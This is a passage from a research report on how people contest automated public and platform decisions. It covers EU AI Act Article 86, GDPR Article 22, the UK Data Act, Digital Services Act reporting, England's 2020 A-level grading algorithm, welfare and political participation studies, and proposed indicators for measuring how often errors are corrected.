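- It is a right to an explanation only, so a person who discovers an error needs some other law to contest the decision.
- It covers only systems on a list known as Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, migration and essential services.
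- EU and national law can create exceptions.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first.

The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 86, although Article 22 could cover it.

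It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying parts of it in November 2025, and the amending law was published in July 2026. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

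The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, did not change or postpone Article 86. The right therefore seems to have applied since August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules do not apply until December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use in December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If an authority uses one of these older systems to help decide a benefit claim in 2028, a claimant it refuses may therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

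### Britain's change, and a similar proposal in the EU

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its version of Article 22. Organisations may now use software alone to make most significant decisions, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

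Britain has kept the right to contest automated decisions, but correcting mistakes now depends more on people using it. Under the earlier prohibition, an organisation needed a specific justification before it automated a decision. Now it can usually go ahead without one, and the people affected have to notice mistakes and object. The correction rate could therefore fall even though everyone keeps the right to contest, and the Act does not require organisations to publish how many people use that right.

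The Commission proposed something similar for the EU in 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states no longer included this change. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must still negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

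### Why nobody knows how often people use these rights

The GDPR does not require organisations to report how many solely automated decisions they make, how many people contest them or how many succeed. Without these numbers, researchers cannot calculate appeal or overturn rates for decisions covered by Article 22. Court cases are a poor substitute because they leave out everyone who gave up after the first refusal.

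Many people may never contest a decision because they do not recognise that they have received one. Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses a hypothetical based on a real Dutch case. A restaurant owner applies online for a pandemic grant, and the website tells her she is ineligible without giving a reason or letting her correct or resubmit the form. When she asks the office responsible, she learns that the message was a formal refusal. Legal experts from different countries disagreed about how to classify the message, though many accepted that it could be a decision. Conticelli expects that the owner could challenge a refusal made without reasons or a hearing. But someone who mistook the message for a technical fault would not know there was a refusal to challenge, even if a clerical mistake had caused it.

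Staff can also discourage people from challenging a decision. AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* describes a French welfare caseworker who told people having trouble with the system that "there's nothing you can do, it's the algorithm's fault". Campaigners had to file freedom of information requests to get the details of an algorithm that affected 13 million households. They obtained the details in November 2023, and statistical analysis then showed that the algorithm treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people as potential fraud risks.

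Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Their ability to contest a decision depended on their dealings with officials and on support from third parties, so a right that each person exercises alone may be of little use to someone without that support.

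In a separate experiment with online participants, explanations and a way to appeal made automated decisions seem fairer. Human oversight had no clear effect, although a later study found a positive one. These results concern perceived fairness, and a process can seem fair while correcting few errors.

### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms count

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest online platforms since 2023 and to most others since February 2024. A platform that removes or demotes a post, stops payments to a user or closes an account must normally send the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, the ways to challenge it, and whether software found the content or made the decision. The platform also sends a copy, without personal data, to the Commission's public database.

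Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. They can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs them little or nothing, but the platform does not have to follow the body's decision.

Platforms must publish reports at least once a year, or every six months if they have more than 45 million users in the EU. The reports must cover:

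- the restrictions they imposed on their own initiative, by type and method of detection
- complaints, their outcomes, the number of decisions reversed and the median time taken
- disputes before the independent bodies, their outcomes and the share of rulings the platform carried out
- indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools

This list covers more steps in a challenge than the figures American health insurers publish. The share of rulings carried out is especially useful because it shows whether people who won received a remedy.

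### Calculating the rates for a platform

A hypothetical example illustrates what these figures can and cannot show. A platform restricts 10 million posts in six months, and software makes 90% of the decisions.

| | Software decided | A person decided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts restricted | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Complaints from their authors | 270,000 | 80,000 | 350,000 |
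| Decisions reversed | 108,000 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Appeal rate | 3% | 8% | 3.5% |
| Overturn rate | 40% | 15% | 34% |
| Restrictions reversed, as a share of all | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The overturn rates make the software look much worse than the human moderators, yet the platform reversed the same share of all decisions in each group. Whether the software makes more mistakes depends on how many mistakes are among the 97% of its decisions that nobody contested. The DSA does not require platforms to break down complaints by whether software or a human made the original decision, so a reader might see only the last column.

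The public database cannot fill this gap because each entry records whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated, but not whether the user complained or whether the complaint succeeded. Researchers can count the automated restrictions in the database and the complaints in a platform's report, but they cannot match the complaints to the restrictions.

The total can be misleading too, because the DSA also lets people complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported. Suppose the invented platform received 150,000 such complaints and changed its decision in 15,000 of them. Adding them to the table would raise the apparent appeal rate to 5% and lower the overturn rate to 27%, although nothing had changed for the people whose posts it restricted. Anyone calculating these rates from a real report first has to separate the two kinds of complaint.

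The reported error rate needs similar care because the DSA does not define it. The invented platform could report the share of automated decisions it reversed, 1.2%, as its software's error rate, but that would treat every uncontested restriction as correct. It could instead have staff re-examine a random sample of restrictions, which might produce a much higher figure. A platform that used this better test could look less accurate than a competitor that relied on complaints.

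### How reliable the database is

Platforms fill in the database themselves, and outside researchers have found serious problems with it. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X (formerly Twitter). The platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure, and some of its categories did not suit what they needed to report.

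That audit covers the database's first months, and some of the problems may have eased since. In July 2025 the EU introduced standard templates for the reports, which should make platforms easier to compare, but companies may still count different events. For example, when closing an account, one platform might record a single restriction, while another might record one for every post that disappears. The second would report far more restrictions and a lower appeal rate.

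The largest platforms must also pay for an independent compliance audit every year. An auditor with access to internal records could follow a sample of restrictions from the original decision through any complaint to the final outcome, which outside researchers cannot do.

### From posts to benefits and visas

Content moderation resembles benefit and visa decisions in some ways. An organisation applies general rules to many individual cases, often with software, and most people never challenge the result. A platform can also show a post to fewer people without the author noticing, much as an agency can miscalculate a payment that the recipient has no reason to check.

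Platform decisions and benefit decisions differ in their stakes and in the standard of correctness. Having a post removed rarely leaves someone unable to pay rent, although losing an account can cost a trader their income. Complaining to a platform may take a few clicks, whereas a disability claimant may need medical evidence and have to wait a year for a hearing. Platform appeal rates are therefore a poor guide to normal appeal rates for benefits.

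Platforms also write most of the rules they enforce, so a reversal often means only that the platform misapplied its own terms, not that it broke the law.

A public agency could still adopt most of the reporting duties, with some changes.

| Duty on platforms | Version for a public agency |
|---|---|
| State in each notice whether software was involved | State whether software made the decision, calculated the amount or selected the file for a check |
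| Report complaints and reversals | Report them for internal and external review, separately for each use of software, with settlements and withdrawals |
| Report the median time for complaints | Report the time from the original decision to the remedy, including the wait for a tribunal |
| Report the share of independent rulings carried out | Do the same for tribunal and court rulings |
| Report the error rate of automated tools | Have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of adverse decisions, including uncontested ones |

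The first duty would be the most useful addition, because neither the Medicare Advantage figures nor the British tribunal figures show which decisions involved software. AlgorithmWatch also proposes a public register of the systems that authorities use. A register would help campaigners and researchers find a faulty system, but a person with a refusal letter would still need to know whether that system was used in their case.

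Agencies should not copy the public database of individual decisions unchanged, because removing names from a benefit file may not hide the identity of someone with a rare illness in a small town. An agency could instead publish totals and give approved researchers secure access to the individual records, with a case number that links each decision to any later challenge.

The last duty in the table would take the most staff time, but Danish experience suggests that it is manageable. AlgorithmWatch reports that a software error in Denmark wrongly cut many people's welfare benefits, and municipalities had to check every case by hand. Each check took between 30 minutes and three hours. At that pace, re-examining the 400 files suggested in the first section would take 200 to 1,200 hours, or five to 30 weeks of full-time work for one person. Interviewing the claimants as well would take longer.

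## Collective protest and political participation: England's 2020 exam grades and survey evidence

On 13 August 2020, students in England received A-level results in which a statistical model had lowered about 281,000 grades below their teachers' recommendations. Students take A-levels at 18, and most university places depend on them. After street protests and legal challenges, the government replaced the lowered grades with the teachers' recommendations four days later, compared with thirty-two months for the equivalent change in Robodebt.

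### How the model set a grade

The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and wanted the pattern of results to stay close to earlier years. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and a ranking of students in each subject.

The teachers' grades were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), these grades would have put 65% of A-level results at B or above, compared with 51% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more optimistic than others, so using the grades unchanged would have favoured students at the most generous schools.

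Ofqual's remedy was a formula that people had designed, with no machine learning. It started from the share of a school's past students who had reached each grade in the subject. It then adjusted that share if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors:

Predicted share = past share + match rate × (expected share for 2020 students − expected share for past students)

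The expected shares came from the national relationship between earlier exam results and A-level grades. The match rate was the proportion of students whose earlier results the exam boards could find.

In Ofqual's worked example, 35 students at one school take the same subject. In the past, 19.7% of the school's students got an A or A*, the top two grades. The prediction for 2020 is 19.7 + 0.89 × (22.2 − 18.8) = 22.7%, or about eight students, so the top eight in the teachers' ranking get an A or A*. Because a few past students had failed, the student ranked 35th fails too. The exam boards then made small national adjustments, which could change the grades of students close to a grade boundary. For a class of this size, the calculation used the teachers' ranking but not the grades they had recommended.

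### Why small classes were different

A school's past results are a poor guide when few students take a subject. Ofqual therefore measured group size using the harmonic mean of the number of students entered in 2020 and the total number in the past years on record. This type of average stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. If it was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula alone determined how many students got each grade. In between, Ofqual blended the two. For example, a class of 6 at a school with 30 past students in the subject has a harmonic mean of 10, so the teachers' grades and the formula each counted for half.

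Since teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes tended to do better. Ofqual expected this and could have kept national results level by marking down everyone in larger classes, but it decided this would be unfair and let the totals rise. The share of music students with an A or A* rose by 16.5 percentage points, while in psychology, which has large classes, it rose by 0.5.

Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm*, by barristers involved in one of the legal challenges, argues that the small-class rule helped private schools at the expense of state school students in large classes. Ofqual's own figures are consistent with this.

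| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

*Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later study for the regulator by Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, looked at students whose grades had fallen by three or more in total across their subjects. After accounting for schools and subjects, it found no evidence that poorer students were more likely to be in this group. This seems to count against the barristers' complaint, but they were complaining about differences between types of school, which an analysis that adjusts for the school can miss. Background data were also missing for more than 40% of students at private schools and sixth-form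 colleges.

### Were the lowered grades wrong?

The model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. No one can calculate a correction rate for these decisions, because no student sat the exam that would have shown which grade they deserved. Noden and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the teacher or the model was more accurate for any one student. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, more than 90% of its predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 subjects, but a student can lose a university place over a one-grade error.

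No court decided whether the model was lawful, since the government withdrew the model's results first. The case is therefore good evidence about people's collective power to contest decisions, but poor evidence about whether errors get corrected.

### From results day to reversal

Times Higher Education's *Uncertainty mounts as A-level appeals guidance withdrawn* reported that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced less than 48 hours before results day that students could appeal based on their mock exams. On Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules on which mock exams would count, but suspended them within hours. Gregory and Barnes (2020), in *A-level results*, reported that students protested outside Downing Street that weekend.

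According to FE Week's *Confirmed*, Williamson insisted on the Saturday that there would be no U-turn. Scotland had already gone back to teachers' grades, and Wales and Northern Ireland announced similar moves on Monday morning. England followed the same day. Students would now keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from west London, had started a petition that more than 250,000 people signed. On the Friday, his lawyers sent Ofqual a letter arguing that the model exceeded Ofqual's legal powers and broke data protection law. A second claim, by the campaign group Good Law Project, concerned the lack of proper ways to appeal, according to Monckton Chambers' *New term and summer round-up*.

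Parfitt-Ford was happy with his own results. *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!*, by Foxglove, the campaign group that supported him, says he acted for his fellow students. This made his challenge unusually hard to end, because Ofqual could not have satisfied him by raising his grade. In the first Robodebt test case, cancelling one debt had been enough to end the case.

Foxglove credits the reversal to the threat of judicial review, the petition and "national disgust". Nobody can separate the effects of these from those of the other three governments' example or the confusion over appeals. The official explanations stress the problems with appeals. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* reports that Williamson said the inconsistencies were greater than an appeals process could resolve. In *Statement from Roger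 Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised for the anguish and admitted that expecting schools to appeal had burdened teachers.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that the regulators' staff in the four UK nations had barely checked individual results before releasing them, because they expected appeals to deal with any problems. With so many grades in dispute, correcting the rule was easier than hearing the cases. A large number of challenges can therefore lead an institution to fix its rule, not only to restrict the right to appeal, as Arbel fears.

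Official appeal figures leave out nearly all the grade changes made in 2020. According to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2021), schools formally challenged 3,550 grades at A-level and AS, a lower qualification. That was about 0.45% of grades, and exam boards changed 1,420 (40%) of those challenged. Students could not appeal themselves, and a school had to show something like a data error or a faulty procedure. The reversal, one of the largest corrections of automated decisions in British history, replaced nearly 200 times as many grades as appeals did.

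The correction also probably gave many students better grades than they would have earned in an exam. At least 37.7% of A-level grades ended up at A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. The Office for Statistics Regulation says that a key cause of public dissatisfaction was the belief that the model had widened the gap between rich and poor students, but that the regulators' analyses showed no such widening.

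### What made collective action possible

The students had several advantages that people affected by automated decisions usually lack.

| Condition | Exam grades, August 2020 | A typical benefit, care or visa refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Everyone heard on the same day | Letters arrive over months or years |
| Something to compare with | The teacher's grade, and classmates' results | Often no second opinion, and no known fellow claimants |
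| Share of the group affected | 68% of students had at least one grade lowered | Often a small minority, scattered across the country |
| Allies | Schools, parents, lawyers, the press | Perhaps an adviser or a relative |
| Urgency | University places at stake within days | Losses that build up slowly |
| A replacement decision | Teachers' grades already on file | Staff must reassess each case |

Comparing results mattered most at the start. A student with a disappointing grade might have blamed themselves, but a teacher who saw a whole class marked down could tell that the fault lay elsewhere. Felstiner and colleagues describe this step as the move from naming to blaming. By contrast, Australians who received a Robodebt letter had no way of knowing whether their neighbours had received one too, until volunteers began collecting stories online.

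Ofqual could replace every grade within days because a database already held the alternative grades, and the switch required no large refunds. Reversing Robodebt was far more expensive. Protest is probably more effective when giving in is cheap, so the same amount of protest may achieve less against a benefits agency than it did in the exam case.

Organisations can supply some of the missing conditions. Palmiotto and Ozkul (2024), in *Contesting automation*, describe a database that then held fifty legal cases about new technology in the public sector, fifteen of them about migration. They found that individuals can seldom contest such systems and that civil society groups take most of the action. These groups usually must first find out how a system works. In Britain, Foxglove used freedom of information requests to investigate software that sorted visa applicants by risk. The Home Office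 withheld some information, but Foxglove learned enough to file for judicial review.

In Germany, the Society for Civil Rights worked with a journalist to investigate how the asylum authority extracted data from applicants' phones. A federal court ruled in 2023 that the authority could not do this routinely without first considering other available evidence. That ruling limited the practice for everyone, as a class action eventually did for Robodebt. But such cases take years and depend on a few organisations choosing the right system to investigate, so counting them measures those organisations' resources as much as the public's power to contest decisions.

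The exam protest also influenced the arrangements for 2021. When the education secretary explained them that January, he said the government would trust teachers rather than algorithms. This is a fairly clear example of Pettit's inhibitory control. However, the Office for Statistics Regulation worries that fear of a backlash will stop public bodies from using statistical models that would help people.

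### What people learn from a welfare office

Students could expect the government to listen, but people who depend on benefits may have learned that it won't. *Lessons of Welfare* (Soss, 1999) compared two American programmes, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which supported poor families, and Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), which supports disabled former workers. Soss interviewed 25 recipients from each programme, then used national election survey data to check whether the differences he found between the two groups also appeared in the wider population.

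AFDC caseworkers could summon clients, question them about their private lives and cut their payments. Clients tended to conclude that speaking up was pointless or might make things worse. SSDI clients dealt with the agency less often, usually on their own initiative, and more of them thought it would respond if they raised a problem. Both groups came to expect the same of government in general. In the survey data, AFDC recipients were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, while SSDI recipients were not.

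If Soss is right, an agency that ignores complaints leaves errors uncorrected and also teaches people not to complain, so the appeal rate may keep falling even after the agency improves. The experience could also discourage them from taking part in elections, which would connect decisions about individuals with the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

The obvious difficulty is that people on the two programmes differed before they ever applied. Bruch, Ferree and Soss (2009), in *From Policy to Polity*, tried to deal with this by using a survey of families that recorded many of the other things that might keep people from taking part in politics. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Receiving Aid, Receiving Respect* summarises the results:

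- Head Start, a preschool programme that involves parents, increased participation in the community.
- Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced AFDC, reduced civic and political participation.
- Public housing assistance, in which tenants rarely deal with officials, had no effect.

Bruch and colleagues also found that TANF recipients took part less in states where the programme had shorter time limits, stronger work requirements and harsher penalties. Comparing states is useful because it shows people on the same programme under different rules, although strict states may also discourage participation in other ways.

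These findings are consistent with two opposite predictions about automation. Replacing an intrusive caseworker with software might spare people a humiliating experience and leave their political confidence intact, as with public housing. Or it might remove the only official who could have listened, and lead people to conclude that nobody will. The studies predate most automated decisions and cannot show which outcome is more likely.

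*Political Underrepresentation Among Public Benefits Recipients* reports that in one Pennsylvania county 45% of people on major benefit programmes voted in the 2020 election, compared with 84% of other residents. But poverty, illness and frequent moves also keep people from voting, so the way agencies treat recipients explains at most part of this gap.

Other researchers doubt that policy affects participation so regularly. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* reports that universal programmes generally produce engaged voters, but only some means-tested ones do, depending on how generous they are, whether people realise that the help comes from government, and what they learn about their own influence. The best test of causation comes from Oregon, which used a lottery in 2008 to choose which poor adults could apply for public health insurance. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein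 later checked who had voted. Gaining insurance raised turnout that November by about 7%, but they found no effect at later elections up to 2010. The lottery tested the effect of receiving a benefit rather than of being treated well or badly by an agency, but it suggests that some of these effects fade quickly.

The Institute for Responsive Government's *Constituent Voice* (2025) draws on interviews with 31 agency staff and 260 people enrolled in American health and food programmes. It argues that people commonly assume that users of these programmes cannot take part in governing them, and that agencies could improve both their services and democracy by consulting users more consistently.

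### Are people less willing to challenge an algorithm?

Unlike comparisons of welfare programmes, experiments can isolate the effect of automation. Researchers describe the same decision to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that a person made it and the other that an algorithm did.

In 2020, David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon compared how people judged decisions about employees made by algorithms and by humans. They ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a larger experiment in an organisation with 1,654 participants. People thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair because they assumed it had reduced a person to numbers and ignored their circumstances. This perceived unfairness should make people more inclined to object.

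Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli found nearly the reverse in 2021. When a decision produced racial or gender disparities, people were less likely to call it biased and less willing to act against it if an algorithm, rather than a person, had made it. Participants assumed that an algorithm applies the same rules to everyone. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2023 across eight studies of hiring. Discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person, and participants were less likely to hold the company responsible.

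The findings are compatible because both depend on a belief that algorithms ignore what is particular about a person. That belief makes an algorithm look unfair to someone with unusual circumstances and fair to someone worried about prejudice. Automation may therefore encourage one kind of complaint ("it didn't consider my case") and suppress another ("it treats people like me worse"). Parfitt-Ford's slogan, "grade the student, not the school", was a complaint of the first kind, though his supporters also argued that the model favoured private schools.

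Who decides a challenge also affects how willing people are to bring it. In two experiments with 1,822 participants, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were more inclined to go to court if a human would decide the case, even though they expected an algorithm to be cheaper and faster. If tribunals automate their own decisions to clear a backlog, some people with good cases may not bring them.

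None of these experiments observed a real appeal. Participants mostly judged scenarios in which they had nothing to lose, and they knew that an algorithm was involved, while many people who receive a refusal letter don't know this. An agency could run a more realistic test by randomly varying whether its letters mention the software and counting the appeals.

### What surveys and country indices could detect

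Political scientists use the term "external efficacy" for the belief that government responds to people like oneself. (Internal efficacy is confidence in one's own ability to understand and take part in politics.) The American National Election Studies survey has measured external efficacy since 1952 by asking whether people agree that public officials don't care much what people like them think. About a quarter of Americans agreed in 1960, and about two-thirds in 1994. Most of that loss of confidence came before any agency used modern AI, so factors other than AI can change the answer substantially.

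One question in the trust survey of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, almost directly measures belief in people's collective power to contest decisions. Respondents rate how likely it is that a badly performing public service would improve if many people complained about it. In the 2021 and 2023 surveys, roughly four in ten thought an improvement likely. Most national samples have about 2,000 people.

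Robodebt illustrates how sensitive a national survey question about whether complaints work would be. About 2.6% of Australian adults received one of the scheme's debts. Suppose that 40% of adults, including 40% of those who received debts, had believed that complaints work, and that every recipient who believed this stopped believing it because of the scheme. The national figure would fall from 40% to about 39%. With 2,000 respondents in each survey, the difference between two surveys has a margin of error of about three points, so they could not reliably detect the fall. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 18,000 respondents per survey, and even then the results would not show whether Robodebt, a recession or a change of government had caused the fall.

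A survey limited to people who had been refused a benefit would need far fewer respondents. If researchers asked the same question of 500 people refused by software and 500 refused by an official, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about six points, which is small enough to detect a large loss of confidence if the groups were otherwise similar.

Country indices also have the problem of relying heavily on experts. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden, asks several specialists on each country to rate, for example, whether people have effective access to justice and whether officials apply the law impartially. The World Justice Project, an American organisation, combines expert questionnaires with household surveys. It scores countries on whether people can complain about public services and get a response, and on whether agencies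 follow due process.

V-Dem's 2025 report found that the level of democracy experienced by the average person in the world had fallen to its 1985 level. The World Justice Project found that the rule of law had weakened in 57% of countries in 2024 and 68% in 2025. These trends mostly reflect governments concentrating power and pressuring courts, the press and opponents, and they appear in countries with little automation as well as those with a lot.

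Experts can also rate only what they know about. In 2019 the World Justice Project ranked the Netherlands fifth in the world for the rule of law, the same year the country's highest administrative court finally abandoned an interpretation of the law that had ruined thousands of parents. The ranking may have been fair overall, since one bad scheme has little effect on an average across a whole legal system. For the same reason, a country could keep an excellent score while people in one automated programme lost almost any chance of getting a wrong decision changed.

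## What the cases share, and a set of indicators drawn from them

Challenges failed at different steps in different cases, except for the English exam grades, where they succeeded. The table lists the step that mattered most in each.

| Case | Step that failed or held | Kind of automation | Best number available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Changing the rule failed, although most people who reached the tribunal won | Fixed rules | 32 months from the first ruling to the change |
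| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Fair review failed, because the highest court shared the department's reading of the law | A trained model chose files for staff to check | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims |
| Medicare Advantage, United States | Filing failed, while most appeals succeeded | Software assists reviewers, to an unknown extent | 3.6 million unappealed denials in 2024 |
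| Benefit appeals, Britain | Reaching the tribunal became harder once internal review was compulsory | None involved in the change | Appeals down 79% in a year |
| Court claims, United States and England | Filing became easier, with uncertain effects on remedies | Chatbots that claimants use | 41,490 American cases with a self-represented party in a year |
| Automated decisions under European law | Learning of the decision often fails | Fixed rules and trained models | No count of challenges under Article 22 |
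| Exam grades, England | Changing the rule succeeded | Fixed statistical formula | Four days to the reversal |

### What recurs and what differs

In almost every case, nobody knows how many of the unchallenged decisions were wrong. Medicare Advantage is a partial exception, because federal auditors re-examined a sample of denials from one week in 2019.

Records also rarely show which decisions involved software. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* comes closest to showing this, by comparing the companies that review requests for insurers. In June 2024 naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that uses nH Predict, handled half of all requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility at 19 insurers. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that reviewed requests themselves denied 11% and other contractors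 denied 9%. The difference could come from naviHealth's software, its staff or the patients whose requests it received.

Rules usually changed slowly, but for different reasons. The Australian department avoided a binding ruling, the Dutch court issued one in the department's favour, and English ministers backed down before any court ruled. The fall in British appeals did not involve software. A measure that covered only one step, or only automated offices, would have missed or misrepresented several of these cases.

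### From fixed rules to AI models

Most of the harm in these cases came from rules that people wrote. Robodebt and the exam grading used fixed formulas, and the debts in the Netherlands came from an interpretation of the law. The cases are therefore better evidence about institutions that use software than about AI models.

Many of the lessons should still apply to neural networks, because several steps in contesting a decision do not depend on the technology. A short deadline, an unpublished ruling or a strategic settlement obstructs a challenge in the same way whether a formula or a neural network produced the decision.

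Rule correction may be harder with a trained model. Averaging was a single method, so a ruling against it applied to everyone whose debt relied on it. A model might misjudge one applicant because of a rare illness and another because of a gap in their records. Both could win their appeals without exposing a fault that affects anyone else. To change the system, challengers would probably have to show how the agency chose, tested or used the model, which takes evidence from many files.

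Even re-creating the disputed decision can be difficult. Anyone can redo Robodebt's averaging on paper, but an agency that has replaced its model may be unable to show what the old one did. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a government system produce the same output from the same inputs when someone challenges it, which requires the agency to keep records of each version.

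*The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) argues that government decisions become more opaque as agencies move from rule-based software to statistical models, machine learning and large language models. It counts at least 55 automated systems that the British government has used, many of them poorly understood. Simple systems can also be opaque if they are kept secret, as Robodebt's arithmetic was. Landau and colleagues think good design could make advanced systems easier to contest than current ones. An auditor with access to a model can change one fact in thousands of files and see which results change. This test would be impractical with human officials.

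A reasonable guess is that AI models will affect the correction of rules more than the correction of individual errors, but none of the seven cases tests this.

### Ten indicators

Each indicator below needs a comparison with the period before automation or, preferably, with similar offices that did not automate. The last two columns show what to expect if automation is causing erosion and what to expect if something else explains the change.

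| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Erosion predicts | A rival explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice received | People who know of the decision, the reason and how to challenge it ÷ people with an adverse decision | Survey of people drawn from decision records | A fall after automation | The same fall in other offices, because all letters got worse |
| Appeal rate | Challenges ÷ adverse decisions, at each stage | Agency and tribunal records | A fall while the error rate holds or rises | A fall along with the error rate, because decisions improved |
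| Overturn rate | Decisions changed ÷ challenges decided | Agency and tribunal records | A fall, with more errors among the decisions that reviewers uphold | A fall because more people with weak cases appeal |
| Correction rate | Wrong adverse decisions put right ÷ all wrong adverse decisions | Random re-decision and appeal records | A larger fall in automated offices | An equal fall everywhere, for example after a legal aid cut |
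| Errors left standing | Wrong adverse decisions not put right ÷ all applications | Random re-decision and appeal records | Usually a rise | A fall, because greater accuracy outweighs fewer corrections |
| Time to remedy | Median time from adverse decision to payment or treatment | Linked agency, tribunal and payment records | Longer waits after automated decisions | Longer waits for everyone, because the tribunal holds fewer hearings |
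| Gap between social groups | Correction rate in one group ÷ correction rate in another | Re-decided files linked to age, disability, income and language | A wider gap after automation | A gap that was already there, or that vanishes within each type of case |
| Access to help | People who got help with a challenge ÷ people who wanted it | Survey of people drawn from decision records | Fewer corrections even among people with help | Less help, and fewer corrections only among people without it |
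| Time to rule correction | Date the rule changed − date of the first successful challenge on a ground that affects others | Rulings and agency policy records | Longer delays for rules that software applies | Equal delays for rules that staff apply by hand |
| Success of collective challenges | Group challenges that changed a rule ÷ group challenges brought | Register of class actions, campaign claims and representative complaints | A fall for automated systems | A fall for all systems, because campaign groups lost funding |

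Landau and colleagues call notice essential to contesting a decision, and want the notice to tell people that a system was automated. A survey should therefore also ask whether respondents think software was involved, and researchers should compare the answers with the agency's records.

Gaps in denial rates between groups need careful interpretation. In the inspector general's figures for June 2024, insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in a nursing home, compared with 11% from everyone else. Some of this gap may be justified, since the residents already receive some care. Only re-examining files from both groups would show whether insurers wrongly denied residents more often, or corrected those errors less often.

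Time to rule correction can be measured only for rules that have been corrected. A list of corrected rules drawn up in March 2018, a year after Carney's first ruling, would have omitted Robodebt. Researchers should therefore list every successful challenge on a general ground and report the share that led to a new rule within, say, a year. Such challenges are rare, so the figure will need several years of data from many agencies.

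### Re-deciding a random sample

Measuring the correction rate requires someone independent to decide a random sample of cases again. American unemployment insurance already has a similar programme. According to U.S. Department of Labor guidance, states select random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators audit them.

*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) describes how states review denied claims for unemployment benefits. Each state examines at least 150 cases a year in each of three categories: workers who had earned too little, those who had lost their job for a disqualifying reason, and those who had failed some other condition, such as looking for work. Investigators read the file and conduct new interviews. The interviews matter because oral evidence was the main reason British tribunals gave for overturning decisions. Over ten years, between 9%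 and 19% of denials were improper, meaning the worker was entitled to the benefit.

The programme counts errors separately from improper denials. In California in 2023, 97% of denials for low earnings contained an error, often because the agency had not followed the procedure for considering more recent wages. Only 26% were improper, because most of these workers would not have qualified anyway. Treating every error as an improper denial would have overstated the rate of improper denials almost fourfold.

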